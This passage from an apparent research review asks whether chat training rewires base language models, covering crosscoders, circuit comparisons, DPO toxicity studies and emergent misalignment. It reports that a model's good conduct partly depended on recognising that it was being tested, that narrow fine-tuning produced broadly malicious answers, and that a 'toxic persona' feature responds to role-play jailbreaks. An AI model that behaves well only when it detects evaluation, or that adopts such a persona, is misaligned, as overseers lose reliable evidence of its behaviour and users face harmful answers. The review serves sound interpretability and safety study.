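Galichin and colleagues conclude that refusal arises from changes in how existing features fire and not from completely new representations. The first claim is well supported, at least for part of the mechanism, but the second is more doubtful. The best combination of 64 chat latents had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it accounts for 0.51² ≈ 26 percent of that direction's squared length. The base list accounts for about 12 percent. The causal tests show that the 26 percent matters, but they can't show whether the remaining 74 percent comes from existing or new representations.

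The prompts also differed in format. Galichin and colleagues read the chat model's activation at the last token of its chat template, just before the answer begins. Because base models have no template, the researchers read the base model's activation at a line break after the instruction. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one cancels anything the format adds equally to both. But the subtraction doesn't help if the chat model has learned to collect its assessment of the request at the template tokens, while the base model keeps the same information at the harmful words. The work on template tokens that Minder and colleagues cite makes this quite plausible. Some of the missing overlap could then come from reading the base model at the wrong position.

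This confound doesn't affect the web-text comparison, in which both models receive identical tokens. Running the chat model on the plain format and the base model on the chat template would show how much it affects the refusal lists. The causal tests were also all run in the chat model, so the latents on the base list might have a larger effect in the base model, whose later layers could use them differently.

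### Letting one latent fire at different times

To allow for drift, the tied crosscoder gives each latent three strengths: a shared one, *s*, which applies to both models, one for the base model alone, *p*, and one for the chat model alone, *c*. The reconstructions become

*ĥ*(base) = *b*(base) + Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ) *d*ᵢ(base)

*ĥ*(chat) = *b*(chat) + Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ) *d*ᵢ(chat)

If the sparsity penalty treated all three strengths alike, training would not favor the shared one, which is the same problem that causes Latent Decoupling. The tied crosscoder therefore multiplies the penalty on *p* and *c* by a factor η, which its developer set to 2. Suppose a concept has strength 1 and a direction of length 1 in both models. The penalty is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 with the shared strength and 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 with two separate strengths, so training favors the shared one. If only the chat model uses the concept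 on some token, the penalty with the chat-only strength is 2 × 1 = 2. The shared strength would have the same penalty but would also add a component to the base reconstruction that doesn't belong there, so training favors the chat-only strength.

The developer trained a tied crosscoder with 16,384 such groups on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The groups with the most chat-only firing relative to shared firing mostly concerned assistant behavior, such as recognizing instructions, writing step-by-step lists and refusing. One refusal group fired on refusals to users in the chat model, while its base-only firing was strongest on legal and medical disclaimers. This suggests that chat training merged several kinds of declining and warning into one response. However, the chat examples came from conversations and the base examples came from web text, so disclaimers might have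 been the nearest thing to a refusal in the web text.

In these experiments, every group with chat-only firing had even more shared firing, so the developer found no concept that belonged to the chat model alone. This suggests that the chat model reuses existing concepts rather than forming new ones. But a factor of 2 also makes training more likely to merge different concepts into one group, and the developer suspects that a lower value might reveal some entirely new ones.

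#### Features that start to occur together

The developer suggests that chat training makes a feature fire on different inputs by changing which features go together. Web text contains harmful questions that people answer and harmless requests that they refuse, so in a base model, the features for harmful content and refusal should be only loosely connected. Chat training rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, which should strengthen that connection.

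A small experiment on Gemma 2 9B supports this. For each model, the developer made one list of latents that fired more on prompts likely to lead to "I cannot" than to "Yes", and another of latents that fired more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The intersection ratio of the two lists was about 0.19 in the base model and about 0.39 in the chat model.

The change is in the expected direction, but some of it may come from differences between the separate dictionaries used for the base and chat models. The intersection ratio also depends on the length of the lists. For example, two random halves of a dictionary would have a ratio of 0.33, because they share a quarter of the latents and together cover three quarters. The developer calls the experiment simple and accepts that there could be another explanation.

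For a more controlled test, the developer built a toy model from two copies of Gemma 2 2B. The developer fine-tuned the first copy to complete texts that end in "blue" or "green" with the correct word. For the second, the developer swapped the two words in half of the examples, which tied the two colours together. In a standard crosscoder trained on both copies, one latent appeared exclusive to each copy. Both latents promoted the words "blue" and "green", and their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97. Changing how the two concepts go together was enough to make one old feature appear as two new ones in the crosscoder. This agrees with the earlier toy model by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues.

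The result was less clear-cut when the developer compared the second copy with the original model. The crosscoder found a latent exclusive to the fine-tuned copy but none exclusive to the original. The closest match was a shared latent, with a similarity of 0.91.

### Following one dictionary through post-training

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* applies a similar method to a large, publicly released model. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot and checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. The team then compared an early snapshot with the final model and ranked the latents by how much their average strength had changed.

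The latents barely changed on pre-training documents but changed a lot on ordinary chat questions, though most of those affected represented the format of a human-assistant conversation. On scenarios that Anthropic had written to tempt the model into misconduct, the latent with the largest increase responded to fake or suspicious content. The team measured the latents only on the prompts for these scenarios, so the increase can't come from the model's own remarks about being tested. A latent for mystical and often harmful AI personas was among those that weakened.

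Anthropic thinks the model may have been able to recognise tests near the start of post-training, and that this recognition later became more salient. If so, this is feature drift, in which an existing feature comes to fire more strongly on particular inputs. The drift also seems to affect behavior. In 100 tempting scenarios, the unaltered model never misbehaved. When the team suppressed directions related to recognising tests, including the one for fake or suspicious content, misbehavior rose to at most 8 or 9 percent, and for many of the directions it stayed at zero. Suppressing ten randomly chosen latents produced no misbehavior. But the activity of four of the test-related latents explained only a small part of why the model behaved well in some trials and badly in others.

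The early snapshot had already had some post-training, so the comparison misses the first and possibly largest part of the change from a base model. The finding about text still applies more widely. Anyone who compared the two snapshots only on pre-training documents would have concluded that almost nothing had changed.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a small model through reinforcement learning on maths problems. They trained the dictionary on activations pooled from the starting model and all later checkpoints, so that it would not favour either end of training. Over 600 steps, the intersection ratio with the starting model fell gradually from 1.0 to 0.716 in a late layer. About ten latents accounted for most of the change in average strength. Those that strengthened mainly marked arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and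 new steps in an answer.

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) also found that, after a larger Qwen model was fine-tuned on maths, the change was concentrated in a small subset of latents. Both studies began with chat models and trained them on one subject, so they are better evidence about late, narrow training than about how a base model becomes an assistant. Du and colleagues' dictionary also left 52 to 54 percent of the variance unexplained, so it could have missed many changes. Their 0.716 isn't comparable with the 0.1 to 0.5 in *Feature Drift*, because Galichin and colleagues counted only tokens with divergent activations.

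### Recombined concepts and changed triggers

Galichin and colleagues interpret drift as a sign that fine-tuning "recombines existing concepts rather than learning new ones". They cite other work that found that features for backtracking in reasoning and for misaligned personas already exist in base models. This supports the second statement in the mask argument, that the two models have largely the same concepts.

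When a shared feature fires on different inputs in the base and chat models, that counts against the third statement, that they carry out the same computation. Earlier layers determine whether a feature fires, so if two models read the same text and different features fire, something earlier in the computation must differ. This holds even if the chat model uses only concepts the base model already had. The refusal lists in Gemma 2 2B suggest the kind of change shown in the earlier six-feature example.

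Defenders of the mask picture can fairly reply that the change could be tiny at its source. Suppose chat training strengthens one early feature for "an assistant is answering", and this feature replaces 60 of the 100 later latents with others. The intersection ratio then falls to 0.25 because of a single changed connection. The ratio measures how many latents differ, not how many separate changes caused the difference.

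This reply fits the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that training an assistant mostly teaches the model which format to answer in. Their evidence was that fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples produced a competitive chat model. Galichin and colleagues think their refusal study shows that fine-tuning does more than select a format. That seems right about behavior, because the chat model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but a base model playing a careful assistant would have to do so too.

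One way to test the reply is to prompt the starting model into the role and see whether its latents shift as they do in training. Du and colleagues tried something close to this by putting worked examples in front of the maths problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the examples raised the starting model's accuracy from 39.6 to 74.8 percent, almost the 76.0 percent that reinforcement learning achieved without examples. On MATH-500, a harder set, they raised it from 36.0 to only 45.2 percent, compared with 61.4 percent after reinforcement learning. The latent shifts caused by the examples and by training had a correlation of 0.46. So a prompt can reproduce a good part of the drift, as the mask picture predicts, but not all of it.

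Du and colleagues also identified a small set of latents that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8 to 24.2 percent, while removing a set of formatting latents made almost no difference. Switching the arithmetic latents on in the starting model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 percentage points gained through training, which suggests that training did more than switch them on. Both models have these latents, but the trained model keeps them active while it writes its answer, whereas in the starting model their activity gradually fades. Du and colleagues established this only for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and their causal tests on larger models were inconclusive.

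## What circuit comparisons and cross-model interventions show

Circuit comparisons trace the connections in each model, so they can show changes that a list of the features that fire in each model would miss. They are the most direct evidence on whether a chat model computes the way its base model does, although they cover only a handful of tasks.

### How researchers find and compare circuits

To find a circuit, researchers start with pairs of prompts that differ in one detail that changes the right answer, such as "12 + 7 =" and "12 − 7 =". They run the model on both. They then run the first prompt again, but replace the signal that one component sends to another with the signal from the second prompt. If the right answer to the first prompt becomes much less likely, the model uses that connection for the task. Researchers call this path patching.

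A large model has far too many connections to test one by one. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, therefore use a faster method that estimates the effect of each replacement:

score = |(*e*(corrupted) − *e*(clean)) · *g*|

Here *e* is the signal passing along an edge for each of the two prompts, and *g* is the gradient of the loss, averaged over five points between the two signals. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with the signal, so multiplying it by the change in the signal estimates the change in the loss. Wang and colleagues treat the 5 percent of edges with the highest scores as the circuit.

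To check a circuit, researchers switch off the components outside it, often by replacing each one's output with its average, and measure what the remaining components can do alone:

faithfulness = performance of the circuit alone / performance of the full model

They can then compare two circuits by their nodes or by their edges. Suppose a base model's circuit has four nodes and the edges A→B, A→C, B→D and C→D. The chat model's circuit has the same nodes but the edges A→B, A→D, B→C and C→D. The circuits share only two of their six distinct edges, so their edge overlap is 2/6, or about 0.33. Comparing only the nodes would miss this difference, just as listing the features missed the changed connection in the toy circuit.

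### Rewired circuits and reused circuits

Wang and colleagues studied three base models (Pythia-1.4B, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B) on five kinds of maths problem: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. They chose problems the base models did badly on. For example, fine-tuning all of Pythia's weights raised its accuracy from 15.7 to 91.5 percent on sequences and from 18.3 to 79.2 percent on sums with numbers up to 300.

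Wang and colleagues extracted the circuit at each checkpoint during training and found that its edges changed two to three times as fast as its nodes. This held for all three models, whether they trained every weight or used LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights. The added and deleted edges were mostly in the middle layers, while the earliest layers hardly changed. They conclude that fine-tuning reorganises a model's connections into a new circuit.

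Some evidence suggests that the changed edges matter. When Wang and colleagues gave extra trainable weights to the five layers with the most edge changes, Pythia reached 92.2 percent on sequences, compared with 81.7 percent when they picked five layers at random. On multiplication and division, however, the difference was only half a percentage point.

The factor of two to three is harder to interpret. The method selects edges, and a node normally counts as part of the circuit as long as one selected edge touches it. A component with ten selected edges could swap nine of them for others and still count as an unchanged node. Edges would therefore tend to change faster than nodes even if the rewiring were modest. The rate is also an average over successive checkpoints, calculated as

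change rate = average of (edges changed since the last checkpoint / edges in the first circuit)

An edge that drops out and later returns counts as two changes, so the rate measures turnover during training, which can exceed the difference between the first and last circuits.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave Llama-7B short texts about the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q…") and tested whether it could name the object in one of them. They used path patching to find a circuit of 72 attention heads that did this as well as the full model. One group of heads collects information around the earlier mention of the box, and another finds the position of the object in the text. A third group passes that position to the end of the prompt, where a fourth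 uses it to retrieve the object.

They then tested the same 72 heads, without any adjustment, in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B:

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
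| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Guessing would give 14 percent accuracy, and randomly chosen sets of heads scored almost zero. Every group of heads whose job Prakash and colleagues could establish kept that job after fine-tuning. When they copied the output of the object-fetching heads from Goat or FLoat into Llama-7B, Llama-7B became as accurate as the fine-tuned model. They conclude that fine-tuning strengthens an existing mechanism without fundamentally changing it.

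The faithfulness scores make the old circuit look more complete than it is. Goat is 16 percentage points more accurate than Llama-7B, but its 72 heads alone account for only 7 of those points. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, including roughly all of the original 72.

#### Why the two studies disagree

The models in the two studies started with different abilities. Llama-7B could already track the boxes fairly well, so training could build on a working method, while Pythia got most of its maths problems wrong and had less to build on. Wang and colleagues offer this explanation. They also trained and tested on the same kind of problem, whereas Goat and FLoat got better at tracking boxes as a side effect of training on arithmetic.

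The scoring also differed. Prakash and colleagues tested whether the same heads could still do the task together. Their test switches off the other heads but keeps the fine-tuned connections among the 72, so the circuit could score well even if fine-tuning had changed many of those connections. They also counted every feedforward block as part of the circuit, so the test can't detect changes in those blocks.

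The edge count has the opposite weakness, since a circuit could lose many edges while following the same procedure. The method keeps a fixed 5 percent of edges, so an edge that works exactly as before can drop out just because others have become stronger. Wang and colleagues checked how stable their circuits were when they altered the test questions, but the change rate doesn't subtract that instability. Neither paper runs both methods on both tasks, which would show how much the method and the task each contribute to the different results.

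Vicuna is the only chat model in either study, and its circuit was almost identical to its base model's. This supports the mask picture, but the support is limited. Conversation training barely changed how well the model tracked boxes, so there was little new behavior for a changed circuit to explain.

### Circuits in base models and their chat versions

Several studies from 2026 compare base and chat models more directly, and most find that the chat model uses the base model's components at different strengths. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) identifies 189 attention heads that the base version of Qwen3-4B uses to learn how to label things from examples in its prompt, then tests the same heads in the chat model. On prompts whose labels were arbitrary symbols or rare words, removing those heads hurt the chat model exactly as much as removing every attention head.

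When the labels are ordinary words, the model's answer depends on the balance between the examples and the words' usual meanings. Both influences were about 2.5 times as strong in the chat model, and the balance between them hardly changed. The paper concludes that post-training "did not rewire the readers", meaning the heads that read the examples. But those heads accounted for all of the examples' influence in the base model and only 79 percent in the chat model. Other heads also suppressed the influence of word meaning much more strongly after post-training. So the main pathway remained, but other parts of the network contributed more to the result.

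*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studies why Llama-3.1-8B accepts a user's wrong answer, and finds a more selective change in strength. The heads that retrieve the correct answer worked almost the same in the base and chat models. But the ten early heads that most strongly carried the stated opinion in the chat model had an average effect of 0.116 there and only 0.051 in the base model. To make the comparison fair, the prompts for both models stated the wrong answer as a bare claim, without "I think".

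A change in a signal's strength can be enough to reverse a decision. Suppose a model agrees with a user whenever the opinion signal is larger than the signal for the right answer, which is 0.08. The model gives the right answer when the opinion signal is 0.051 but agrees with the user when it is 0.116, even though every component and connection is still there. Whether this counts as the same computation depends on whether one compares the model's parts or its behavior.

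Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, found a similar mix of preserved components and changed behavior when a prompt contradicted what a model had learned in training. They compared base and chat versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. The chat models were much more likely to reject a false claim in a short prompt, but this difference disappeared when the claim came in a coherent passage with apparent evidence. The researchers describe the underlying circuit as preserved and expect interpretability tools developed on base models to transfer directly to chat models. That seems reasonable for finding the relevant heads, but less safe for predicting whether a chat model will believe the prompt, since the base and chat versions differed in how readily they did so.

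Edge overlap needs a baseline, and *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) provides a useful one. The paper studies anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls a model's estimate towards it. Base and chat models shared many of the top 5 percent of edges for this effect, and their overlap was only slightly lower than that between the circuits for low and high anchors within a single model. The paper also describes a test that goes beyond counting edges, in which researchers select a circuit in one version of a model and measure its faithfulness in the other.

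Even a network's response to damage seems to come from pre-training. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examines neurons that normally push against the model's answer but act as backups when researchers disable part of the network. All 11 neurons that opposed the answer in both the base and chat versions also became backups in both. Instruction tuning made some neurons oppose the answer more sharply, but the base model already had the backup behavior.

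How post-training changes circuits may also depend on the type of training. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines whether reinforcement learning preserves a base model's circuits better than supervised fine-tuning does, by measuring how much of the trained model's performance the old circuit can still recover. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites Zhang and colleagues, who found stronger and more widely spread activity along edges after reinforcement learning in which the model trains on its own fresh answers. Changes after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, were weaker or inconsistent.

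These direct comparisons cover about half a dozen narrow tasks, mostly in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. None traces how a base model and its chat version describe themselves, keep up a character over a long conversation, or decide whether to refuse a dangerous request. Those cases matter most for the mask picture.

The choice of tasks also makes researchers more likely to find preserved circuits. Comparing how two models do something is hard unless both can do it, so researchers tend to test abilities the base model already has. For example, the study of backup neurons used only items that each model answered correctly, and the study of sycophancy used only questions that worked for both models. If Wang and colleagues are right that rewiring is greatest where the base model starts out weak, such comparisons will usually miss the largest changes.

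### Small changes spread over many layers

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how training suppresses a behavior that a base model already has. They used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small base model, write less toxic text. Each training prompt came with a harmless continuation, marked as preferred, and a toxic one.

Part of the explanation lies in the feedforward blocks of GPT-2. Leaving out constant terms, each block adds a weighted sum of learned vectors to the activation *x*:

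output = σ(*x* · *k*₁)*v*₁ + σ(*x* · *k*₂)*v*₂ + …

The key vector *k* determines how strongly a neuron fires on an activation, and the value vector *v* is what the neuron then adds. The function σ leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and brings most negative ones close to zero. Lee and colleagues found value vectors that make insults and obscenities more likely. When they subtracted one of these vectors from the activation at the last layer, the average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

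After DPO, the score was 0.208. Yet every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, and the toxic key and value vectors were almost unchanged. The activations reaching the toxic neurons had shifted, so those neurons fired less. Lee and colleagues say the training bypassed the toxic vectors and left them in place.

The shift came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers, and it worked in a surprising way. Most neurons are inactive on any given token, but in GPT-2 an inactive neuron usually has a slightly negative strength instead of exactly zero. Most of the value vectors had moved in the direction opposite to the overall shift, and the negative strengths reversed their effect. Suppose that 10,000 inactive neurons each have a strength of −0.1, and training moves each value vector by −0.001 along some direction. The total shift along that direction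 is

10,000 × (−0.1) × (−0.001) = 1

A shift of that size can keep a later neuron from firing. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are so small and widespread because DPO penalises the model for moving far from its original predictions. They contrast this with work by Jain and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on synthetic tasks without such a penalty and found that the models learned thin "wrappers" in the late layers.

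Later work disputes how much the toxic neurons explain. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) took several models from before DPO and set only their toxic neurons to their post-DPO activation levels. This reproduced only 2.5 to 24 percent of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. The toxic neurons do fire less after DPO, but most of the reduction must come from elsewhere. The paper calls the earlier explanation incomplete and argues that the weight changes do more than steer around toxic neurons.

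Both sides of the debate about masks can cite this case. The base model's toxic vectors survived, as one would expect if training only covered them up. But the change ran through many earlier neurons rather than forming a separate layer on top of an otherwise untouched network. The case also shows that a similarity of 0.99 between weights is weak evidence of similar behavior. Still, GPT-2 medium is small, and this training taught it to avoid one kind of text without making it an assistant.

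### Moving directions and layers between models

Researchers can test whether a shared direction does the same job in two models by taking it from one and adding it to the other. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, did this for backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version further trained into a reasoning model.

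They ran the reasoning model's written solutions through both models. For each model, they averaged the activations at layer 10 about 8 to 13 tokens before the points where backtracking began, then subtracted the average over all the solutions. This gave two directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, one from each model. They added each direction to both models while the models were writing:

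| Source of the direction | Effect on the base model | Effect on the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | Backtracking |
| Reasoning model | No backtracking | Backtracking |

The direction from the base model induced backtracking in the reasoning model about as well as the reasoning model's own direction did. Neither direction induced backtracking in the base model. The direction from the base model also doesn't directly raise the probability of words like "wait", so the later layers of the reasoning model must turn it into backtracking. Ward and colleagues suggest that it represents a more abstract concept, which the base model already had and the reasoning model learned to use differently.

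This is the clearest published example here of a shared representation with different effects in two models. It supports the view that the base model already had the concepts, but contradicts the inference that shared concepts imply shared computation. The direction explains only part of the backtracking, since it is often present when no backtracking follows and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Adding random noise also made the reasoning model write "wait" more often, though the effect was much smaller than the direction's. Ward and colleagues examined only one reasoning model.

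A defender of the mask picture could reply that the base model can backtrack but wasn't writing as a character who would. Perhaps training only made that character the default, and the direction causes backtracking whenever the character is active. One could test this by steering the base model after a prompt of worked examples in which someone notices a mistake and starts again. If the direction then caused backtracking, the difference between the models would look more like a choice of persona than a new connection.

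Such results also vary by case. The original model's later layers could already act on the fine-tuned model's direction in the oven-temperature example from Kassem and colleagues, but apparently could not act on the backtracking direction, at least in the contexts Ward and colleagues tested.

Dumas and colleagues replaced whole layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model with layers from its chat version, a few at a time, and questioned the resulting hybrids. With half of the layers replaced, the hybrid began to follow instructions but kept the base model's blunt style. When asked who had trained them, early hybrids answered "ChatGPT by OpenAI". The model correctly identified itself as Gemma, trained by Google, only when the replacements reached layers 20 to 25, near the end of the network.

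Their explanation is that the early chat layers represent the speaker as a chatbot. The remaining base layers turn "chatbot" into the name most common in their training data, while the late chat layers turn it into "Gemma". If so, the two models share a representation of a chatbot but connect it to different names. The result also suggests that different parts of the assistant depend on layers at different depths, since instruction-following appeared well before the correct name.

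The result is suggestive but informal, since Dumas and colleagues report it in a footnote and don't say how often each answer appeared. Nobody trained the hybrids to work as complete networks, so mismatched layers could cause a wrong answer, but they are less likely to be the whole explanation when the wrong answer is coherent and specific. The late change of name fits the idea of a thin final layer for at least one fact about the assistant, but a name is probably among the easiest parts of a model's character to change.

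### Separating a changed model from a changed dictionary

Most of these comparisons use attention heads, neurons or layers, which have fixed places in both models. Circuits made of features are easier to interpret, but researchers need a dictionary to find them, and the dictionary can introduce changes of its own. Friedman and Song (2026) tested this in *Circuit-Diff* by editing single facts in Gemma 2 2B, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. They traced the edited model's features with a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary that approximates the feedforward blocks and lets each feature write to several later layers.

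They used four combinations of model and dictionary:

| | Original dictionary | Dictionary fine-tuned on the edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | A | D |
| Edited model | B | C |

A and B differ only in the model, and A and D differ only in the dictionary. A and C differ in both, so a researcher who compared only those two could not attribute the result to either difference.

The original dictionary worked less well after an edit, mainly where the model had changed. The score for how well its features accounted for the model's output fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but hardly changed on prompts about other facts. Friedman and Song tried to repair the dictionary by fine-tuning it on general text, but one edited fact made so little difference on such text that training stopped almost immediately without recovering the score.

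Fine-tuning the dictionary caused a different problem when Friedman and Song increased the number of edited facts to 50. As a control, they applied the fine-tuned dictionary to the unedited model. The resulting features matched those from the original dictionary with a similarity of only about 0.2, even though the model had not changed. Without this control, they could have mistaken a change in the dictionary for a change in the circuit.

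Noise can also make circuits look more different than they are. Across 500 separate edits, 94.4 percent of the feature nodes in the edited model's circuit graph seemed new when Friedman and Song counted every node that had appeared. The share fell to 14.0 percent when they ignored changes no larger than those on prompts about unedited facts. Of the six scores they used to rank nodes by how much they had changed, the only one based purely on edges did no better than random selection at finding features that affected the answer. Their edges connect dictionary features, unlike those of Wang and colleagues, but the result is still a reason to test changed edges causally before treating them as evidence of a new way of computing.

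Chat training changes far more than 50 facts, so these problems are likely to be worse when researchers compare a base model with its chat version. A frozen base dictionary may lose detail where the chat model differs most, while a dictionary fitted to the chat model may split old features in new ways. Testing all four combinations of model and dictionary would show how much of the circuit seems to change when only the dictionary changes, though it would not fix either dictionary.

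## Small training changes with large effects, and what persona studies add

In the GPT-2 toxicity experiment, tiny weight changes had a large effect on behavior. This is a counterexample to another argument that defenders of the mask picture can make, that a network still works in nearly the same way if post-training changes its weights by only a few percent. A calculation with a single matrix shows how a small change can have a large effect.

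### How much a small update can do

Take a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and fill it with independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/4,096. Its overall size, called the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

‖*W*‖ ≈ √(4096² × 1/4096) = √4096 = 64

The largest singular value measures the most that the matrix can stretch any input. For a large random matrix of this kind, it is about

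(√4096 + √4096) / √4096 = 2

Now add the update

Δ*W* = 2*uv*ᵀ

where *u* and *v* are vectors of length 1. This is a rank-one update. It measures how much of the direction *v* the input contains and adds twice that amount of *u* to the output. Its Frobenius norm is 2, or about 3 percent of the original matrix's, and the old and new matrices have a cosine similarity of about 0.9995. But the update can stretch an input by a factor of 2, so it is as strong as the strongest direction already in the matrix.

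The update's effect depends on the input. The original matrix turns a typical input of length 1 into an output of length about 1. If the input points along *v*, the update adds a component of length 2. A random input overlaps with *v* by only about 1/64, so the update adds a component of length about 0.03. A researcher who averaged over random inputs would see almost no change.

Random noise with the same Frobenius norm, spread over the whole matrix, would have a much weaker effect. Its largest singular value would be about 0.06, so it could not change the output much for any input. Two training runs can therefore change the weights by the same overall amount but differ by a factor of about 32 in the most they can change the output for an input.

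A rank-one update is also the simplest kind of new connection. If *v* represents "the assistant is answering" and *u* represents "a villain is speaking", the update makes the assistant's turn activate the villain feature. Both features could have existed before the update, as in the earlier toy circuit. Trained matrices aren't random and the exact ratios will vary, but the two ways of measuring size give different results for them too.

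### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

The best-studied example of a small training change with a large effect is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rates as 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a wider set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misbehavior largely disappeared.

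Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked for the smallest change and the smallest model that would produce the effect. They used LoRA adapters, which add low-rank updates to a model's weights. A rank-32 adapter adds up to 32 read-and-write pairs like the one above, and a rank-one adapter adds a single pair. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report that this work produced the effect with a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix, and in models with only 0.5 billion parameters. They also report that models with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40 percent of the time while staying coherent 99 percent of the time. They don't link those rates to the rank-one adapter, so a single pair may not be enough to produce them.

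In a companion study, Soligo and colleagues averaged the activations on misaligned answers and subtracted the average on aligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model's activations made it misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models made them better aligned. When a model had several rank-one adapters, different adapters seemed specialised for different kinds of misbehavior. So "misaligned" may describe more than one change in a model, even when the updates are very small.

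Wang and colleagues found evidence against a simple version of the idea that emergent misalignment happens because chat training only restrains a malicious network, and a little bad training loosens the restraint. They used a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so there was less restraint to remove. Before narrow training, it gave misaligned answers 7 percent of the time, in a few specific areas. After training on incorrect advice, it became broadly misaligned to about the same degree as the safety-trained version did. The lack of safety training alone had therefore not made it broadly malicious. But the model had still been trained as an assistant, so the experiment can't show what a base model would do.

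Wang and colleagues got the same effect with incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, car maintenance and maths, so the bad examples don't have to be about code. They also got it by rewarding bad answers during reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. A score for each answer carries much less information than a written example, so the researchers suggest that training may have drawn on a representation the model already had. The written reasoning of models trained this way sometimes mentioned another character, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona".

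### The toxic persona feature

To find the representation itself, Wang and colleagues then trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from its pre-training data. They ran 44 test questions through the chat model before and after narrow training and selected 1,000 latents whose average activation had increased. They then steered the original chat model with each one and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers without making more than 10 percent of answers incoherent.

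The strongest of the ten latents was one the researchers named "toxic persona". On pre-training text, it responds most to the speech of morally questionable characters, and in chats it responds to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misbehavior. The change in its strength also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Several of the other nine latents concern sarcasm, including one for long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

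When 5 percent of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona latent was already noticeably stronger, although the model gave no misaligned answers on the test questions. Training on a larger share of bad examples did produce misaligned answers.

A little further training on good data reversed most of the effect. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent after 35 small training steps on secure code, and to 0.5 percent after the same number on correct health advice. This fits the idea that the model had only switched characters and could easily switch back, but it fits equally well with the idea that one strong connection had formed and further training weakened it.

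Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each model, they trained one copy on harmful advice and another on good advice about the same subject, then compared the two to exclude changes that come only from the subject matter. The harmful copies gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 percent of the time, while the copies trained on good advice almost never did.

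About a fifth of the 126 candidate features produced misalignment when used to steer the aligned models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature for "uncensored" or "evil" jailbreak characters raised the misalignment rate to 62 percent, compared with 35 percent after fine-tuning on harmful advice. The strongest feature in Qwen2.5 7B reached only 16 percent, less than fine-tuning did. Features chosen at random from the same lists of changed features produced almost no coherent misalignment.

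The size of the change in a feature's strength did not predict how much steering with that feature affected behavior. Most of the 200 features that increased most had no obvious connection to alignment and represented things such as prompt structure. These findings are another reason not to judge a change's importance by its size. They also mean the persona features explain one important effect of the training but need not describe most of what changed.

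### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Other researchers have looked for representations of character without starting from a misaligned model. Marks and colleagues base much of their argument on two studies.

Chen and colleagues found directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, which they call persona vectors. Pushing a model along one of these directions produces the matching trait. Training data, a system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) and examples in the prompt can each increase or decrease activity along the direction. The researchers also broke the vectors down into SAE features. The vector for evil includes features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, all of which are active on pre-training text that illustrates them.

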